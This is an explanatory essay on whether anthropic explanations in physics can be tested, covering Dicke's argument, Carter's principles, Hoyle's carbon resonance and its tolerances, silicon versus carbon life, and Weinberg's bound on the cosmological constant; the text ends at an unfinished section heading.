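# Can anthropic explanations be tested? What it takes to predict a physical parameter from the existence of observers

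## What an anthropic prediction is and what it requires

An anthropic explanation in physics accounts for the value of a quantity by the fact that people exist to measure it. If the value were very different, few or no people would exist to measure it, so those who do exist should expect a value near the one they find. Physicists have proposed such explanations for the age of the universe, the weakness of gravity and the energy density of empty space. Most of these explanations assume that other universes exist in which the quantity takes other values, and much of the controversy comes from that assumption. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), the prevailing view among cosmologists is still that a theory of many universes makes no testable predictions and so isn't science. The paper is the tenth in a series intended to overturn that view.

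A *parameter* is a number that a theory does not determine and that must be measured instead. For example, the standard model of particle physics, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, does not determine the electron's mass. Experimenters measure it (about 1/1,800 of a proton's mass) and put the value into the theory. In *On making predictions in a multiverse*, Aguirre counts twenty-odd such parameters in the standard model and about a dozen more in cosmology.

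In this context, a *vacuum* is a state that space can settle into, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. Each vacuum has its own particles, forces and parameter values. Some theories allow only one vacuum, while others allow a great many. String theory, a candidate for a single theory of gravity and quantum mechanics, may allow 10⁵⁰⁰ or more, a figure cited in *Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory* (Weinstein, 2005). Physicists call the whole set of vacua the landscape.

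A *multiverse* is a set of regions or universes that actually exist and have different parameter values. A landscape alone is not a multiverse, since a state that a theory allows might not exist anywhere. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes the usual account of how these states come to exist. In this account, a bubble of a different vacuum forms inside existing space, as bubbles form in boiling water, and then expands. Anyone inside the bubble would see the same parameter values in every direction. No experiment has confirmed that such bubbles exist. They are unrelated to the parallel branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

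### Dicke, Dirac and the age of the universe

The oldest well-known anthropic argument requires only a selection effect, a bias that comes from how someone gathers data, and doesn't need a multiverse. *The Sap Also Rises* (Earman 1987) illustrates this bias with a fishing net. If fish shorter than six inches can slip through the mesh, a catch in which every fish is at least six inches long is poor evidence about the sizes of fish in the sea.

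In the 1930s the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that two enormous numbers roughly agree. The electric force between an electron and a proton is about 10⁴⁰ times the gravitational force between them. The age of the universe, in a unit of time natural to subatomic particles, is about 10³⁹. Dirac suspected a law of nature behind the match. If the two numbers must always match, the ratio of the forces would have to grow as the universe ages, so gravity would have to be getting weaker.

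Robert Dicke replied in 1961 that the age of the universe isn't a constant of nature. As *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (Lewis and Barnes, 2021) retells his argument, the age is the time from the beginning until someone measures it, and observers can't exist at just any time. The young universe held almost nothing except hydrogen and helium. Stars had to make the heavier elements and scatter them by exploding. Dicke remarked that "carbon is required to make physicists," a line quoted in *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019). Much later, most stars like the Sun will have burned out. Between these two periods, the universe is around 10¹⁰ years old, the figure that *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) gives for the argument as Dicke's research group heard it.

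This explains why the age of the universe is comparable to the lifetime of a star. Carter's *Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology* explains why that lifetime should match the ratio of two forces. The strength of gravity sets how much gas a typical star contains. The star's mass sets its brightness, and dividing the available fuel by the brightness gives the lifetime. In units where the speed of light, Newton's constant and Planck's constant all equal one, the lifetime comes out near 1/m³, where m is the mass of the proton. Dividing by the natural timescale of a proton, which is 1/m in the same units, leaves 1/m², which is also the inverse of the strength of gravity between two protons. Dirac's numbers therefore agree because both depend on the strength of gravity. The estimate and the coincidence both hold only to within a few powers of ten.

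Earman uses probabilities to assess how much Dicke's argument established. Under Dirac's theory the coincidence holds at all times. Under standard cosmology with constant gravity it holds in only one era, so finding it looks like luck, and on a naive reckoning it strongly favors Dirac. Once we take into account that living things like us exist now, the coincidence becomes nearly certain under both theories and favors neither. Earman adds that if one theory made life itself much more probable than the other did, that would still count. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, a 2004 talk, Carter goes further and treats the case as a contest that the anthropic side won, since later work has shown rather conclusively that gravity is not weakening as Dirac proposed. Earman's assessment seems fairer, because Dicke removed a reason for believing Dirac, and other people's measurements then settled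 the question.

### The weak and the strong principle

Brandon Carter introduced the term "anthropic principle" at a 1973 symposium for the 500th birthday of Copernicus. He was objecting to the inference that our position must be ordinary in every respect because the Earth is not at the center of the universe. Carter's *weak* principle is that our location, in time as well as space, is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers." Dicke's argument is the model example. The *strong* principle is that the universe, and hence its parameters, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some stage.

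That "must" has confused readers ever since. Lewis and Barnes compare it to inferring from frost on the ground that the air outside must be cold. In the same way, we infer from our existence that the parameters must allow observers. Carter's version does not imply that observers caused the parameters or that anyone designed them.

Carter wrote that a prediction from the weak principle can be a complete physical explanation, whereas even a rigorous prediction from the strong principle leaves a physicist looking for a deeper theory. The difference arises because the universe is known to have had other eras, so Dicke could ask which of them contain observers, but other values of the parameters may not occur anywhere. To turn the strong principle into an explanation, one has to suppose, "as a last resort," that there is a collection of universes with different parameters. Carter called this a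 world ensemble, and it is now usually called a multiverse.

One of Carter's own examples shows how much such an explanation has to assume. Heavy blue stars carry their heat outward mainly by radiation, and light red stars mainly by churning gas. Both kinds exist only because the strength of gravity lies close to a critical value, and with somewhat stronger gravity all ordinary stars would be blue. Carter guessed that planets may form only around stars that go through a churning phase when young. If that is right, stronger gravity means no planets and presumably no observers. If most universes in the ensemble also have strong gravity, then the observed strength should be about the greatest that still permits planets, as it is. Carter called the idea about planets highly speculative. The explanation depends just as much on how common each strength of gravity is among universes, which facts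 about stars cannot settle.

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), John Barrow and Frank Tipler gave Carter's terms new definitions. Their weak principle covers the values of all physical quantities, so it includes most of what Carter had called strong. It also requires that those values allow "sites where carbon-based life can evolve." Carter had written "observers," and meant to include any extraterrestrials of comparable intelligence. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Anthropic Principles* that the added requirement changes the logical status of the claim. Barrow and Tipler held that their weak principle was a tautology, but it is not a tautology that every observer contains carbon. Their wording turns an argument about where observers can exist into one about where chemistry like ours can exist, which excludes any observers built differently.

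### From a bound to a prediction

Without the reference to carbon, all that remains is the truism that observers find themselves only where observers can exist. Critics have often concluded that this truism explains nothing. Bostrom quotes the philosopher John Leslie's reply that "three fours make twelve" is also a tautology, yet it helps explain why a wood is dangerous after three groups of four lions have gone in and only eleven lions have come out. The arithmetic explains the danger when combined with a fact about the lions. In the anthropic case, the corresponding fact would be that universes with other parameters exist, which is in doubt.

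Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions*, distinguishes an anthropic bound from an anthropic prediction. If observers can evolve only when a parameter lies between some minimum and maximum, those limits are an *anthropic bound*. No one will ever measure a value outside them, whether or not there is a multiverse, so a measurement inside them tests nothing. An *anthropic prediction* is a probability distribution for the value that a randomly picked observer would measure. Some values inside the bound may be very improbable under that distribution, and finding one of them is evidence against the theory.

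The distribution comes from multiplying two functions. Write p(x) for the prior distribution, which is how often each value x of the parameter occurs across universes before anyone considers observers, and N(x) for the number of observers in a universe with that value. The probability P(x) of measuring x is then

P(x) ∝ p(x) × N(x),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to." Values that are common but sterile contribute nothing, and values that are hospitable but very rare contribute little.

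An invented example shows the difference between an anthropic bound and an anthropic prediction. Suppose x can take any value from 0 to 1,000, all equally common, so the prior is flat. Suppose also that the number of observers falls linearly as x grows and reaches zero at x = 10, so N(x) is proportional to 10 − x below that point and zero above it. The anthropic bound is x < 10. The prediction is P(x) = (10 − x)/50 below the bound, so the share of observers who measure a value greater than x is (1 − x/10)². The median is therefore about 2.9, and the upper limit, which only 5% of observers exceed, is about 7.8.

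Suppose someone measures x = 9. Only 1% of observers in this multiverse would find a value that high, so the measurement counts against the theory about as strongly as a one-in-a-hundred result counts against any other statistical hypothesis. A defender who had only the bound could still claim success, because 9 satisfies it. Very low values are also suspicious. The 95% range that leaves out 2.5% of observers at each end runs from 0.13 to 8.4.

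All of this depends on the flat prior. In the table, only the prior (how common each value is) changes, and the observers stay the same.

| Prior p(x) | Anthropic bound | Median | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to x (favors large values) | 10 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Flat | 10 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Proportional to 1/√x | 10 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Proportional to 1/x, starting at x = 0.01 | 10 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

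The bound is the same in every row, while the median falls by a factor of 25 from the top row to the bottom. With the flat prior, 16% of observers measure more than 6 and 2% measure less than 0.1. With the 1/x prior, 2% measure more than 6 and 39% measure less than 0.1. A measured value of 0.1 would therefore count against the theory with the flat prior but fit the one with the 1/x prior, though both make the same claim about which universes can hold observers.

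Another problem with the bottom row is that a 1/x prior needs a smallest value of x, since otherwise the total probability is infinite. Reducing that value from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the median from 0.2 to about 0.02. The smallest value has to come from the physics that makes x vary, because facts about observers can't supply it.

Vilenkin argues for using a flat prior when the underlying physics is unknown. If a parameter can vary over a huge range and observers exist only in a tiny part of it, a prior that changes appreciably only over the huge range will be almost constant across the tiny part. In the example, almost any smooth prior spread over 0 to 1,000 looks nearly flat between 0 and 10. The argument is reasonable, but Vilenkin states that it requires that nothing in the fundamental theory makes zero a special value, and this condition fails for the 1/x prior.

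### What a real prediction needs

Aguirre listed seven steps for making a sound multiverse prediction and remarked in 2005 that no one had come close to carrying them all out. These steps reduce to four requirements.

1. **A theory of what varies.** It has to specify which parameters differ between universes, over what range, and whether they change together or separately. Sometimes this is enough for a test by itself. If no universe in the theory has the value we measure, the theory is false, and nobody needs to count observers. At the other extreme, a deeper theory might fix every parameter mathematically, as many physicists hope, and then the strong principle would have no work to do. Published calculations usually let one or two parameters vary and hold the rest at the values we measure, which is a convenience and may be a poor guide to what a real theory allows.

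2. **A prior, together with its measure.** The measure is the rule for counting, and "how common is this value?" has no answer without one. Aguirre imagines that universes with one value are 10¹⁰ times larger than universes with another. Counting each universe once gives one prior, and counting by volume gives a prior that differs by a factor of ten billion. Volume also grows as a universe expands, so the second answer depends on when one takes the count. If the numbers are infinite, the ratios can depend on the order of counting as well, a problem that string theory's multiverse makes unavoidable.

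3. **A count of observers.** N(x) has to match the measure: observers per universe if the prior counts universes, observers per unit of volume if it counts volume. Since no one can calculate how many observers evolve anywhere, people substitute a proxy that physics can handle, such as the number of galaxies or of stars that might have planets, and the result depends on the proxy. Aguirre warns of a circle here. Someone who takes "a universe just like ours" as the only safe sign of observers will duly conclude that we should see a universe just like ours. What an observer needs in order to exist is itself in dispute.

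4. **An assumption about typicality.** P(x) describes a random observer, and the measurement comes from us. To connect them, one has to assume that we are like a random draw from some class of observers, the reference class. Vilenkin calls this the principle of mediocrity and puts it in numbers: we should expect to find ourselves within the 95% range of the distribution. Weinstein considers the assumption unjustified, while Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a version in which the choice of class makes no real difference so long as the class is large enough. Without some such assumption, the person who measured x = 9 could reply that somebody has to be in the unlucky 1%. In most of science the answer to that reply is to run the experiment again. Here each parameter gives a single draw, and once physicists have measured them all there are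 no more to be had.

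## Hoyle's carbon resonance and whether life needs carbon

In 1953 the British astrophysicist Fred Hoyle predicted that the carbon nucleus has a particular energy level, and experimenters at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) found it within months. This is the success that people most often credit to anthropic reasoning. But Hoyle did not infer the level from the existence of carbon-based life, as the popular story claims, and later calculations make it doubtful that observers need the level to be where it is.

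### How stars make carbon

Stars make carbon late in their lives, after turning the hydrogen in their cores into helium. The core then contracts and heats up. According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), above about 10⁸ K three helium nuclei can combine into one carbon nucleus and release 7.27 MeV. (An MeV is a million electronvolts, and a keV is a thousand.) Physicists call this the triple-alpha process, because "alpha particle" is an older name for a helium nucleus.

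Carbon forms from three helium nuclei in two steps, because three nuclei almost never collide at the same instant. Two helium-4 nuclei first form beryllium-8 (the numbers count protons and neutrons together). Beryllium-8 has 92 keV more energy than two separate helium nuclei, and it breaks up into them again after about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. No nucleus with a total of eight protons and neutrons is stable, so to form carbon, a third helium nucleus has to hit the beryllium-8 before it breaks up.

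Collisions like this would make very little carbon without a resonance. A nucleus can hold only certain amounts of internal energy, called levels, and colliding nuclei are far more likely to fuse if they bring roughly the energy of one of these levels. Carbon-12 has a suitable level, now called the Hoyle state, at 7.654 MeV above its lowest state (*A saga on the γ-decay branching ratio of the Hoyle state*, 2024). Three separate helium nuclei already have 7.27 MeV more energy than carbon in its lowest state, so their motion has to supply only the remaining 380 keV. The excited nucleus usually falls apart again, but occasionally it emits its extra energy as gamma rays and becomes ordinary carbon.

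Write E_R for that gap of 380 keV. At temperature T, the rate of the reaction is

rate ∝ T⁻³ exp(−E_R/kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT, the typical energy of thermal motion, is about 9 to 17 keV in a core that burns helium. The exponential is the reason carbon looks finely tuned. At kT = 15 keV, raising the level by 100 keV would cut the rate by a factor of about 800.

But when the rate drops, the star's core contracts and heats up until fusion again provides enough pressure to hold the star up. If E_R rises by 100 keV, the core has to become only about 26% hotter to bring E_R/kT back to its old value. The hotter core also speeds up the next reaction, in which carbon captures another helium nucleus and turns into oxygen-16, so the carbon could be used up. In our universe some carbon survives because oxygen-16 has no level at the right energy. Its nearest level, at 7.12 MeV, is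 just below the 7.16 MeV that carbon and helium have together, so a collision can't match it.

### What Hoyle predicted

In *When is a prediction anthropic?*, the historian of science Helge Kragh reconstructs how Hoyle came to his prediction. Hans Bethe had calculated in 1939 that direct triple collisions would need about 10⁹ K, far hotter than the Sun's center. Edwin Salpeter proposed the route through beryllium-8 in 1952 and estimated that a hot helium core would contain one such nucleus for every 10¹⁰ helium nuclei. Hoyle took up the problem during a visit to Caltech in early 1953. New models suggested that red giant stars might burn helium at only 1.1 × 10⁸ K, about half the temperature Salpeter had assumed, and in Hoyle's calculations the carbon "kept slipping away into oxygen" as it formed. A resonance at 7.68 MeV would solve both problems by increasing the yield of carbon about ten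 million times and leaving one carbon nucleus for every three of oxygen, close to what astronomers had estimated from the spectra of stars.

A 1940 experiment at Cornell had reported such a level at 7.62 MeV, but a more precise experiment at MIT later failed to find it. Ward Whaling's group at Caltech looked again by firing deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) at nitrogen-14, which produces a carbon-12 nucleus and a helium nucleus. The helium comes out with less energy when the carbon is left in an excited state, so the helium's energy can be used to work out the carbon's energy level. The group found a level at 7.68 ± 0.03 MeV.

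Hoyle based his prediction on the measured abundances of the elements. Kragh found no mention of life in the papers of the 1950s. In a 1957 lecture on science and religion, Hoyle raised the possibility that nuclear laws were designed to promote life, but he did not mention the resonance. He first connected it with living creatures in a 1965 book. Bernard Carr and Martin Rees discussed the resonance in their 1979 survey of anthropic arguments, but concluded that the anthropic principle had not yet predicted anything. Other writers began to call Hoyle's prediction anthropic in the 1980s, and Hoyle did so himself in the 1990s.

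Kragh proposes that an anthropic prediction must concern something unknown at the time and that the existence of life must have led to it or inspired it. Hoyle's prediction meets only the first condition. Even if Hoyle had started from life and reached the same number, life would have added nothing to the argument, because, as the physicist Lee Smolin has objected, the abundance of carbon was already enough. If observers could not exist with the level at a different energy, there would still be an anthropic bound on that energy, even though nobody used it to make an anthropic prediction.

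### How far the level can move

The simplest way to look for such a bound is to move the level in a computer model of a star and leave the rest of the physics unchanged. Mario Livio and colleagues did this in 1989 for a star of 20 solar masses. According to *Stellar Helium Burning in Other Universes* (Adams and Grohs, 2016), they found that raising the level by 60 keV hardly affected carbon production, while raising it by 277 keV left much less carbon. Around 2000, Heinz Oberhummer's group found that stars would make enough of both carbon and oxygen only if the level were within about 100 keV of its real position.

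In *Sensitivity of Carbon and Oxygen Yields to the Triple-Alpha Resonance*, Huang, Adams and Grohs (2018) ran about 2,400 simulations of stars between 15 and 40 solar masses, following each star until it began to form an iron core. They counted a shift in the resonance as acceptable if the stars ended up with more of the element than they started with. "Metallicity" in the table is the share of a star's initial mass in elements heavier than helium.

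| Starting metallicity | Range for carbon | Range for oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (0.01%) | −300 to +500 keV | −300 to +300 keV |
| Like the Sun's (2%) | −300 to +160 keV | −150 to +200 keV |

The ranges in the top row seem more relevant to whether a universe could have carbon at all. The stars in the bottom row have inherited plenty of carbon and oxygen from earlier stars, so they have to make a lot more to pass the test.

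Lowering the level produces more carbon and less oxygen than in our universe. The lower limit of −300 keV comes mainly from the requirement that the star be stable, because the reaction speeds up as the core gets hotter only if E_R is greater than 3kT. Raising the level shifts production toward heavier elements, and a large enough rise makes magnesium and silicon the main products.

These ranges are wide compared with the gap of 380 keV, and Livio and Rees (2018), in *Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse*, describe the tuning as "not fantastic." Huang and colleagues note that neighboring levels of carbon are about 3 MeV apart, so a window 800 keV wide would contain a level about one time in four. Chadwick (2015), in *The 12C Hoyle State and the Multiverse*, used a simple statistical model of carbon's levels and got about 7%. Neither figure is the kind of prior distribution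 an anthropic prediction needs, because nuclear levels don't vary independently. They follow from more basic parameters, chiefly the masses of the light quarks inside protons and neutrons, and the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism.

Connecting those parameters to the level requires calculating the energies of the nuclei involved. Nuclear lattice simulations do this by placing protons and neutrons on a grid of points and applying forces based on the theory of quarks. Physicists can then change a parameter slightly and see how much each energy changes. *Viability of carbon-based life as a function of the light quark mass* (2012) applied this method to the Hoyle state. Using Oberhummer's limit of 100 keV, *Nuclear lattice simulations* (2013) estimated the tolerable change at 2–3% for the quark mass and 2.5% for the fine-structure constant.

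Lähde, Meißner and Epelbaum (2019), in *An update on fine-tunings in the triple-alpha process*, repeated the analysis with the wider ranges from Huang and colleagues. For small changes, the shift in the level is

δE_R ≈ Q_q (δm_q/m_q) + Q_em (δα/α),

where m_q is the average light quark mass and α is the fine-structure constant. The simulations give Q_em ≈ 4 MeV, so a 1% change in α moves the level by 40 keV, and a limit of 300 keV allows α to change by 7.5%.

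The effect of changing the quark mass is much less certain. Q_q depends on two numbers that describe how the force between a pair of nucleons (protons or neutrons) changes with the quark mass. With values fitted to large computer simulations of quarks, the formula gives Q_q ≈ −37 MeV, so raising the quark mass by 0.8% would lower the level by 300 keV. With values from an approximate theory of nuclear forces, it gives about −7 MeV, so changes of around 5% would be acceptable. The central values from the original analysis give about +5 MeV, which reverses the direction of the shift. Lähde and colleagues favor the first result and conclude that a change of about 0.5% would rule out life based on carbon and oxygen. But they also report that the groups running the quark simulations disagree about whether two nucleons would bind at all if quarks were much heavier, and the tight bound depends on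 which group is right.

The latest assessment, *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life* (Meißner, Metsch and Meyer, 2025), still gives a range of 0.4% to 5% for the quark mass, along with 7.5% for the fine-structure constant. Newer lattice work, which simulates the collision of two helium nuclei directly, shows that changing the fine-structure constant has almost no effect on the collision at low energies. Nobody has yet simulated the collision of beryllium-8 with a third helium nucleus in this way. A full treatment would also change every nuclear mass and reaction rate in the star together, which Meißner and colleagues say is beyond present computers.

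Some published limits that look much stricter only mark where a calculation stops agreeing with measurements made in our universe. In *Fine-tunings in radiative α-particle capture on 12C at astrophysical energies* (2026), the same three physicists examined how carbon turns into oxygen. Changing the fine-structure constant by 0.02% moved a peak in the reaction rate by 60 keV and changed its height by almost a factor of two. They state their bound as 0.2%, ten times the largest change they plotted. Either way, they did not calculate how much carbon or oxygen stars would produce at that limit. Their 0.8% limit comes from the deuterium left over from the Big Bang, and observers may not need our exact amount of deuterium.

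### Making carbon without the resonance

Observers need the resonance only if life needs carbon and other processes can't make enough of it. Adams and Grohs consider another way to make carbon. The triple-alpha process matters only because beryllium-8 is unstable, and it is unstable by just 92 keV, less than the shift in the resonance that would ruin carbon production. If beryllium-8 were stable, stars could turn helium into beryllium and later add another helium nucleus to make carbon, without a resonance.

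Adams and Grohs estimated how much physics would have to change to make beryllium-8 stable. According to the lattice results, a change of 2–3% in the light quark masses or about 2.5% in the fine-structure constant could be enough. They also treated beryllium-8 as two helium nuclei in a simple box-shaped trap. Making the trap 8% deeper binds the nuclei by 0.1 MeV, and making it 27% deeper binds them by 1 MeV. They then modeled the stars with simplified equations and with a detailed stellar evolution code. The modeled stars could burn helium into stable beryllium over a wide range of nuclear reaction rates. In some models the star went on to burn its beryllium into carbon, though they did not explore that stage fully.

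The change also has to make beryllium-8 more stable, and Adams and Grohs acknowledge that about half of the possible changes would make it less stable. The problem may be bigger than that, because the lattice simulations found that the energies of beryllium-8 and the Hoyle state move together. If that holds for larger changes, beryllium-8 would become stable when the Hoyle state moves down, a shift that already leaves carbon plentiful. It would become even less stable when the Hoyle state moves up, which makes carbon scarce. Stable beryllium-8 could still allow carbon to form in universes where the Hoyle state had dropped by more than 380 keV, too low for three helium nuclei to reach. So the models show that carbon can form without the resonance, but not how many of the carbon-poor universes this would help.

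A little carbon would form in any case. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei traveling between the stars, collide with heavier nuclei and break them up, and a broken oxygen nucleus can leave carbon behind. Most of the boron in our galaxy probably comes from such collisions, and there are only about two boron atoms for every million carbon atoms. If collisions make carbon about as readily as boron, which is a rough guess, a universe with no other source of carbon would have a few millionths as much as ours. The process also requires oxygen, which would be scarce too if the level were much higher.

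### How much carbon life needs

No one knows the minimum amount of carbon that life needs, but it is below the average for the universe, because life exists on Earth, which has very little carbon. Huang and colleagues give a carbon-to-oxygen ratio of about 0.5 for the solar system and only 0.002 to 0.01 for Earth. They argue that if life can manage with Earth's share, the universe could have perhaps a hundred times less carbon than it does and still support life. Stars would still produce that much if the energy of Hoyle's resonance were about 300 keV higher.

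This assumes that planets elsewhere could keep most of the carbon they started with. Venus is about as poor in carbon as Earth, which suggests that rocky planets generally lose most of it as they form. If they always lose 99%, a universe with a hundredth of our carbon would have planets with a hundredth of Earth's. But many asteroids contain carbon in nearly the same proportion as the Sun, and planets built from them could be much richer in carbon than Earth. Even if planets kept most of their carbon, cosmic rays alone would produce several thousand times too little.

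Too much carbon could also be a problem. Hoyle suggested in 1965 that if carbon were more abundant than oxygen, the planet nearest the Sun would be a large ball of graphite. In both the low-metallicity and solar-metallicity simulations, carbon overtakes oxygen once the level drops by about 35 keV. The lower limit on the level would therefore be much tighter if life needs more oxygen than carbon than if it only needs some of each. It is unclear whether life needs more oxygen than carbon, just as it is unclear how much carbon it needs.

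### Whether life needs carbon

Silicon is the usual candidate to replace carbon. It lies directly below carbon in the periodic table and also forms four bonds. It would also be available, because the simulations generally produce more silicon as the level goes up and carbon declines. The difficulty is its chemistry. The table gives typical single-bond strengths in kilojoules per mole.

| Bond with | Carbon | Silicon |
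|---|---|---|
| Itself | 346 | 222 |
| Hydrogen | 413 | 318 |
| Oxygen | 358 | 452 |

Carbon's bonds with itself and with oxygen are about equally strong, so a carbon molecule can exchange one for the other with little change in energy. Silicon binds to oxygen twice as strongly as to itself, so wherever water or oxygen is present, it tends to end up as silica, the solid that makes up quartz and most sand. The corresponding carbon compound is carbon dioxide, a gas that dissolves in water and that plants can take in and reuse.

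Carbon also forms a wider range of stable bonds and structures than silicon. It forms long chains and rings, durable double and triple bonds with other carbon atoms and with nitrogen, and double bonds with oxygen. Silicon bonds to many of the same elements, but its double bonds are so reactive that chemists usually have to shield them with bulky groups of atoms.

Reaction rates matter as much as bond strengths. Many carbon compounds would release energy by reacting with water or oxygen, but these reactions are very slow without a catalyst, so organisms can use enzymes to control when they happen. A silicon atom is larger than a carbon atom and can briefly form a fifth bond, which makes it easier for water to react with it. For example, silicon tetrachloride reacts violently with water, while carbon tetrachloride hardly reacts.

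These arguments apply to water, and the comparison changes in other liquids. In a very cold solvent such as liquid nitrogen, most carbon reactions would practically stop, and silicon's greater reactivity could be an advantage. In the 2020 review *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life*, the astrobiologists Janusz Petkowski, William Bains and Sara Seager compared several solvents. They found that very cold liquids dissolve too little of almost anything, including silicon compounds, but that sulfuric acid allows a much greater variety of silicon compounds than water does. Even so, they did not consider life based mainly on silicon plausible in any of the environments they examined, and thought silicon was more likely to play a supporting role in carbon-based life.

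The best evidence that silicon could replace carbon in living things comes from chemists who have made silicon do more than it does in nature. They have built long silicon chains, as well as silicones, which have a backbone of alternating silicon and oxygen atoms and can withstand temperatures above 200 °C. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at Caltech evolved a bacterial enzyme to form bonds between carbon and silicon, which no known organism does naturally. But the enzyme itself is a carbon molecule, and silicones depend on carbon side groups for much of their usefulness. This work is therefore better evidence that silicon could supplement carbon than that it could replace it.

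Some writers treat Earth as a natural experiment on whether life could use silicon in place of carbon. Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the mass of the crust and carbon well under 1%, yet organisms build their working molecules from carbon and use silicon mostly for shells and stiffening. This is good evidence that carbon works better on a wet planet, but much weaker evidence about silicon in general, because water and oxygen are close to the worst surroundings for silicon chemistry. Even if silicon were ruled out, observers might still depend on some other element, or on no chemistry at all.

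### From carbon to observers

Every limit that these studies place on the Hoyle state is based on how much carbon or oxygen stars produce. It becomes an anthropic bound only if we also assume that observers need at least those amounts. Physicists often include that assumption in their definition of a habitable universe. For example, *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) requires that stars make carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulfur common, but warns that selection effects can make such arguments circular.

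An invented example shows how much the prediction depends on the premise that observers need carbon. Suppose the level is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of 3 MeV, stars make plenty of carbon in 0.8 MeV of it, and carbon-based observers are equally common throughout that part. If observers need carbon, all of them live in carbon-rich universes, so finding ourselves in one tests nothing. If each carbon-poor universe holds just as many observers of another kind, a random observer has only a 27% chance of living in a carbon-rich universe, as we do. If carbon-poor universes hold a hundredth as many, the chance rises to 97%. The prediction therefore depends on how common other kinds of observers are, and silicon life would change it very little if it were possible but rare.

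Counting only carbon-based observers, as Barrow and Tipler's weak principle does, would avoid the problem, but the bound would then explain only why carbon-based observers live in a universe that contains carbon.

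## The cosmological constant: a prediction made before the measurement

Physicists used the existence of observers to predict the energy of empty space, which nobody did for the energy of the carbon resonance. They worked out a probability distribution before astronomers measured the value in 1998. The measured value fell in the low part of that distribution. How low depends on how many stars form in universes unlike ours, and recent calculations give different numbers.

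### Why the value is a problem

The cosmological constant, written Λ, is the energy density of empty space. Expansion thins out matter but leaves Λ unchanged, so a positive Λ eventually dominates and makes the expansion speed up. The measured value is equivalent to about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, or three or four hydrogen atoms, per cubic meter. That is a little more than twice the average density of matter today.

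Estimates from quantum theory are far larger than the observed value. Every field has some energy even in its lowest state, and the simplest estimate of Λ adds up this energy for waves of all frequencies up to a cutoff, above which the known theory presumably fails. Oh, Peacock and colleagues (2022), in *The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes*, compare several versions. A cutoff at the Planck energy, where a quantum theory of gravity should be necessary, gives about 10¹²⁰ times the observed value, and one at 10 TeV, near the energies that particle colliders reach, gives 10⁶⁶ times. Oh and colleagues consider this method flawed because it gives empty space the pressure of radiation. A calculation consistent with relativity depends mainly on the masses of the known particles, and its result still differs from the observed value by a factor of about 10⁶².

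These estimates don't strictly contradict the measurement, because Einstein's equations allow another constant that could cancel the quantum contribution. The two would have to cancel to at least 62 digits, but not completely. According to *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, physicists almost universally believed until the late 1990s that Λ must be exactly zero, presumably because of some undiscovered principle.

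### Weinberg's bound

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large Λ could be before it prevented galaxies from forming. He assumed that observers need galaxies, because galaxies make stars and hold on to the heavy elements that stars produce.

Consider a ball of matter slightly denser than its surroundings in the young universe. It expands along with everything else, but its extra gravity slows it down. To become a galaxy, it has to stop expanding and fall back. Write ρ for the density of matter in the ball, ρ_V for the density of empty space (which is proportional to Λ), and R for the ball's radius. In general relativity the edge of the ball accelerates at

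−(4πG/3)(ρ − 2ρ_V)R,

where G is Newton's constant. Matter pulls the edge inward and empty space pushes it outward. As the ball expands, ρ falls while ρ_V stays the same. Once ρ has fallen to 2ρ_V, the net push is outward, and a ball that is still expanding will never stop.

Whether the ball stops in time depends on how much denser than average it was at the start. Its speed of expansion obeys

(dR/dt)² = (8πG/3)(ρ + ρ_V)R² − K,

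where K is a constant that measures how tightly gravity binds the ball. The ball stops only if the right-hand side reaches zero. The first term is smallest when ρ = 2ρ_V, where it equals 8πGρ_V R², so K must be at least that large. If the ball starts out denser than average by a small fraction δ, and the average density of matter at that time is ρ̄, then K = (8πG/3)(5/3)ρ̄δR², with R measured at the same early time. Putting these together gives the condition for collapse:

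ρ_V ≤ (500/729) ρ̄δ³.

In *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg state this result from Weinberg's 1987 paper in an equivalent form. One can evaluate ρ̄ and δ at any early moment. While δ is small, it grows in proportion to the size of the universe and ρ̄ falls as the cube of that size, so ρ̄δ³ stays constant.

The condition is easier to interpret in terms of when a galaxy forms. In a universe without Λ, a ball collapses when its excess, extrapolated at the early rate of growth, reaches about 1.69. Substituting that for δ limits Λ to about 3.3 times the average matter density at the time of collapse. So Λ cannot be much larger than the density of matter when the first galaxies formed.

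Astronomers date distant galaxies by redshift, the stretching of their light by cosmic expansion. At redshift z, distances were smaller by a factor of 1 + z, so matter was denser by a factor of (1 + z)³. Weinberg assumed that the first galaxies formed at a redshift of about 4, when matter was 125 times denser than today. His limit on Λ is then roughly 400 times today's matter density, or 180 times the value astronomers later measured. *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* also puts Weinberg's limit at more than 100 times the observed value.

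Compared with an error of 10¹²⁰, a factor of 180 is very close. But the bound depends on the earliest known galaxies, so it has become weaker as telescopes have improved. A galaxy at redshift 10 raises the limit to more than 4,000 times today's matter density. By the mid-1990s, observations had already shown that Λ was far below even the original limit, so the bound by itself could not explain why Λ was so small.

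The argument looked like a failure at first. In his talk *The Cosmological Constant Problems* (2000), Weinberg recalled that early counts of galaxies had suggested a Λ of about 10% of the total density of the universe, with errors wide enough to include zero. Physicists recognized at the time that this was too small for an anthropic explanation.

### From the bound to a distribution

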